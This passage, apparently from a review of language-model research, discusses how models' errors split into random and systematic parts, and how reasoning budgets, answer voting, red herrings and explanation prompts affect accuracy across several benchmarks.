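This does not show that longer reasoning causes random errors, because a model may write more on an attempt when it has started switching between answers. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget instead, accuracy improved and the random share of errors fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Perhaps a larger budget lets a model correct more of its own mistakes. On the multiple-choice tests, the worked examples in the prompt also changed from one attempt to the next, so some of the "random" error was sensitivity to the prompt.

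A model can make fewer random errors than another and still have a higher random share. Suppose one model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a better model has 0.05 of each. The better model's total error is a quarter as large, and it makes half as many random errors, but its random share is 50% instead of 25%.

As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less random on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The trend on easy questions fits the results for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose few errors on elementary questions were almost all systematic. Together, the trends suggest that voting will help more on hard problems than on easy ones. Hägele and colleagues tested averaging on o4-mini, using 320 answers per question. As the theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to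 32, and the bias did not change.

The economics experiment gives some further evidence that reasoning models are less consistent. With a red herring in the problem, models that reason by default changed their answers slightly more often, while models with no reasoning mode repeated theirs slightly more often. Akimitsu describes the second group as settling on one wrong answer, which makes the contrast sound much stronger than it was. The two groups' changes differed by only 0.032 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and only five models had no reasoning mode.

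### What written reasoning changes

A model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so if it has to answer immediately, all its work must fit into the calculation for one token. If it can first write an intermediate result, such as "two halves, then four quarters", it can use that text in the next step. Written reasoning helps a model roughly as pen and paper help a person with limited working memory.

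Experiments confirm that explaining helps models on many tasks. In the economics experiment, adding "Provide a complete explanation" to the prompt raised accuracy by about 6 points. This probably understates the benefit of explaining, because models explained 58% of their answers even without the request, compared with 93% with it. If the request helped only by producing these extra explanations, each one raised the chance of a correct answer by about 18 points (6.2/0.345). This figure is rough because some of the models had already reasoned before writing their visible answer.

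Reasoning improved the overall score on the Spelling Bee puzzles for every model that Tuck and Verma tested with and without it, mostly by removing wrong words rather than finding new ones. But the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did worse as its reasoning budget grew.

Reasoning also did little to protect models from red herrings. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A model that misunderstands a problem can still write a long, coherent solution to the wrong problem.

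GPT-4 had to answer the 2024 entailment items with a single token, so it may have missed some one-step items that it would have gotten right with a sentence of reasoning. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the restriction should have hurt GPT-4 most on items with several steps, where it beat the workers. The school science items were probably hard for another reason, most likely that the prompt did not tell GPT-4 to accept the premise. In that case, written reasoning could even have made its answers worse, because GPT-4 might have rejected the premise on the grounds that rust is not a gas. Researchers could separate the two explanations by rerunning the science items with and without written reasoning, and with and without the instruction to accept the premise.
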